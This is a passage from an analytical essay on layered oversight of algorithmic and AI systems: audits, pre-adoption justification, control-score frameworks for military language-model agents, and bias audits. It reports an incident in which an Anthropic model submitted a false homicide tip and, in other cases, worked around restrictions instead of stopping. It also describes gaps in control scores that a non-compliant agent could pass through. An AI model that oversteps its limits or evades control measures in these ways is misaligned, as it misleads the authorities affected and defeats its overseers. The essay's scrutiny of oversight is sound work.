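Some of these principles conflict. Rotation replaces auditors just as they come to understand a system, so Laux suggests combining some rotation with a minimum standard of competence. Groups can amplify their members' mistakes. Laux argues that if the AI Act's two-person check on biometric matches is meant to improve judgement, it needs a third person, since a pair is almost always too small to gain from pooling opinions. Laux expects all the applicable principles to improve incentives but is less sure that they will improve competence.

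Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about posts on Facebook and Instagram, is a later check on the company's moderation decisions. In 2022 it restored a cartoon about the Colombian police that Meta's partly automated system had removed. The appeal corrected one decision, and the Board heard it only because someone complained.

Laux offers no data, but another field provides strong evidence on incentives. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues changed this for about half of 473 factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

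The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much random assignment alone would achieve. The measurements could be repeated because a second instrument can sample the same chimney. But when an AI system predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, there may be no outcome to check the prediction against for years.

### Proof before use

Laux's principle of justification draws on Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Of the 41 policies that Green reviewed, 20 restrict decisions made solely by a machine, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input without defining the term precisely. Green argues that officials who are free to overrule an algorithm often do so for the worse. In several American jurisdictions, for example, judges frequently overrode recommendations to release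 defendants before trial, which raised detention rates.

Green also objects that these policies protect the people who chose the system. Police in Detroit arrested a man based only on a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the department's leaders had chosen to use the software, which the chief himself said was wrong 96% of the time.

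Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm in two stages before adopting it. In the first, the agency writes a report on whether an algorithm should have any role. Some uses, such as police facial recognition, may be unacceptable however accurate the software is. For the rest, the answer depends on how much individual judgement the decision needs and how well the algorithm has performed in rigorous tests.

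| | The decision needs little discretion | The decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm if research shows that it helps | Only people |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm if research shows that it helps |

If people and the algorithm will work together, the agency must also show that people can oversee it. Green suggests cheap experiments with members of the public to find obvious problems, then tests with the professionals who will use the algorithm. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring how they use it, for instance by checking whether they override it more often for one racial group.

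In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the report. Green's model is an ordinance that Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed in 2018. City departments must publish a report on any surveillance technology they want, discuss it at an open meeting and get the city council's approval.

Some evidence suggests that overseers can do better than Green's general conclusion implies. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the wrong risk scores they received because of a technical fault. This is consistent with the proposal, since a test before adoption would give such an agency grounds for keeping its reviewers.

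Laboratory tests may still predict later practice poorly, because judges' use of risk scores has shifted over time. The proposal also puts the burden of proof on the algorithm alone. An agency that cannot afford the experiments would keep making decisions the old way, and nobody would test how well its staff make them. Green replies that rejecting an algorithm need not mean keeping the status quo, but the proposal sets no deadline for agencies to improve.

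### Putting a number on control

Agencies that buy software can often delay using it while they test it, but armed forces must also keep control during an operation, when conditions change quickly. One framework for autonomous weapons therefore combines three layers with three periods. The technical layer is the weapon and its software, the socio-technical layer is the people who work with it, and the governance layer is the institutions that make rules and hold people to account.

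| | Before use | During use | After use |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Technical** | Tests of target recognition | Built-in limits on area and time | Recorded sensor data |
| **Socio-technical** | Training of commanders and operators | Supervision, power to abort | Debriefing, damage assessment |
| **Governance** | Legal review, rules of engagement | Supervision by higher command | Investigations, courts, parliament |

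The framework's designers compared it with the controls that the Dutch armed forces already use and found at least two gaps. They concluded that autonomy mainly disrupts how people work with machines during use. They also adopted the political scientist Mark Bovens's strict definition of accountability, under which people are accountable if they must explain their conduct to a forum that can question them, judge them and impose consequences. Under this definition, it is not enough for an army to write a thorough report on a failed strike and file it away.

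A grid like this can show which boxes are empty, but not whether the controls in the others work. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) tries to measure control while a mission is under way. Its Agentic Military AI Governance Framework covers language-model agents that interpret orders, make plans, use tools and coordinate with other agents. The framework pairs each of six ways of losing control with a preventive measure and a score between 0 and 1.

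| How people lose control | Preventive measure | What the score reflects |
|---|---|---|
| The agent interprets an order differently from its operator | Tests before deployment, including some with false information | Match between intended and actual interpretation |
| The agent accepts a correction but hardly changes course | Certification that corrections work | Actual change divided by intended change |
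| The agent's own evidence outweighs the operator's assessment | Traceable sources, deference to the operator's overrides | Largest gap between the agent's and operator's confidence |
| Small actions add up to something irreversible | A budget for irreversible actions | Share of the budget left |
| The operator's picture of the agent goes out of date | Regular status summaries that the operator confirms | Time since the last confirmed summary |
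| One faulty agent disrupts a group | Reports of odd behaviour to the operator, a shared budget | Share of agents that respond and follow orders |

The main detective measure is the control quality score, which is the lowest of the six scores, so a good result on one cannot offset a bad result on another. Operators also send probes, harmless orders that look routine, to check whether the agents still respond.

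Corrective measures depend on the score. Below 0.8, operators check more often. Below 0.6, the agent may take only reversible actions. Below 0.4, it needs permission for every action, and below 0.2 it does something safe, such as returning to base. Software outside the agent enforces these limits. Operators can also reset assessments that rest on bad data and isolate agents that no longer respond. Any fall below 0.6 requires a review afterwards.

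Five groups share the responsibility. Developers build in the measures, and procurement agencies test them before buying. Commanders set the budgets and react to the scores. National regulators set standards and audit compliance, while international bodies develop norms and help verify treaties.

Sahoo illustrates the framework with an invented mission in which eight drones watch a river crossing, but reports no trial and accepts that the scores still need calibrating against real data. Twenty-three minutes into the mission, an enemy feeds in false sensor readings, and the control quality score falls from 0.92 to 0.64. The commander orders the drones to ignore the false target. One drone only partly complies, the score drops to 0.58, and all eight lose the power to take irreversible actions. A reset restores control, and the mission is back to normal by the 45th minute.

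In the scenario, the disobedient drone made 40% of the change its commander had ordered. Sahoo divides this by a target of 60%, which gives a score of 0.67, but the alarm for that score sounds only below 0.6. An agent could therefore disregard most of an order without setting off the alarm meant for that failure. Commanders could also never use most of the budget they set, because once an agent has used more than 40% of it, the overall score falls below 0.6 and the rest freezes. At the end of the scenario, the overall score recovers to 0.86, although the drones' remaining budget had already fallen to 0.71 and irreversible actions cannot be undone. This is possible only if the commander enlarged the budget, which the scenario does not mention.

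These faults look easy to fix, and a simulation would probably have exposed them. Two other problems look harder to fix. Operators would have to follow six scores and state their own confidence in many assessments while running the mission. An enemy could also deliberately lower the scores. Jamming would be enough, because an agent that misses a scheduled summary is allowed to take only reversible actions. This restriction is safer for civilians, but it gives commanders a reason to loosen the limits.

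### Eighty-one days in Philadelphia

An incident at Anthropic is an example of slower oversight outside the military. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, one of its models, Claude Haiku 4.5, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. The tip falsely reported a sighting of someone who matched the description in the case. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the model was generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms.

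The tip went to spam, and no homicide investigator received it. The police told CBS News that Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later, and stopped the testing process that had produced it (*Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*). The company informed the police on 7 October, nine days after the discovery, and published a report that Friday. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

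There was no effective real-time oversight, because nobody watched the model closely enough to stop the submission. The company's later review worked as a systemic layer should, finding other incidents, including forms sent to another government website. In most of them, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping, a pattern that one spam message in Philadelphia could not have revealed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), Anthropic is changing the model's training in response and has notified each government agency involved. It has also built tools that detect and block such behaviour automatically, the Greek news site Reporter.gr reports in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*.

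The review came too late to protect the investigation. If the tip had reached detectives, they could have followed a false lead for up to 81 days before anyone told them it was false. It is unclear whether the spam filter would reliably catch such messages or caught this one by luck. Officials have not explained why the filter caught it, though the blank name and contact fields may have helped.

The police had the tip on record from the first night but could not know that a machine had written it. Outside oversight therefore began only when the company chose to disclose the incident. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how many similar cases its search missed. An earlier review of its cybersecurity tests had found three break-ins to real organisations' systems. A company that searches its logs and publishes the results will look worse than one that does neither, so regulators have a reason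 to require such searches instead of relying on goodwill.

### Audits, paperwork and shared blind spots

A legal duty to audit can add a layer of oversight without producing much information. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that screen job applicants with automated tools to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish the results. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so the researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking it.

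Audits have worked better when outsiders measured a system's output. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' software for identifying a person's gender from a photograph. The software made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini and Deborah Raji later tested the companies' updated products on the same set of faces.

| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | After the audit |
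|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |

Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% in the second. The comparison suggests that publicity about the first audit made a difference, although the companies it covered might have improved anyway and could have tuned their software to the test. The auditors did not need permission, and they knew the correct answers. However, they measured only accuracy, and improving a system's accuracy does not necessarily make it suitable for police use.

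Independent checks cost money, and each error found costs more when errors are rare. To avoid relying on reports, the hospital with the CT tool could pay a second radiologist to re-read 50 cleared scans each month. At ten minutes each, this would take about eight hours. But only two or three of the roughly 950 scans cleared each month would contain a missed bleed, so the second radiologist would find one every eight months on average. Re-reading the earlier scans of every patient whom doctors later treated for a bleed would take less time and find more missed bleeds.

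The most serious weakness of layered oversight is that several layers may depend on the same information. Suppose each of three layers misses 10% of errors. If their mistakes are independent, one error in 1,000 gets past all of them. But if 5% of errors don't appear in the records that all three layers use, at least 50 in 1,000 get through, no matter how careful the reviewers are. The outdated database entry for the Minab school got through in this way.

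A fourth layer might help if it used a different source of information, but not if it read the same records. Researchers used a different source to find the cases the sepsis model had missed when they checked its predictions against hospital records that showed who had fallen ill.
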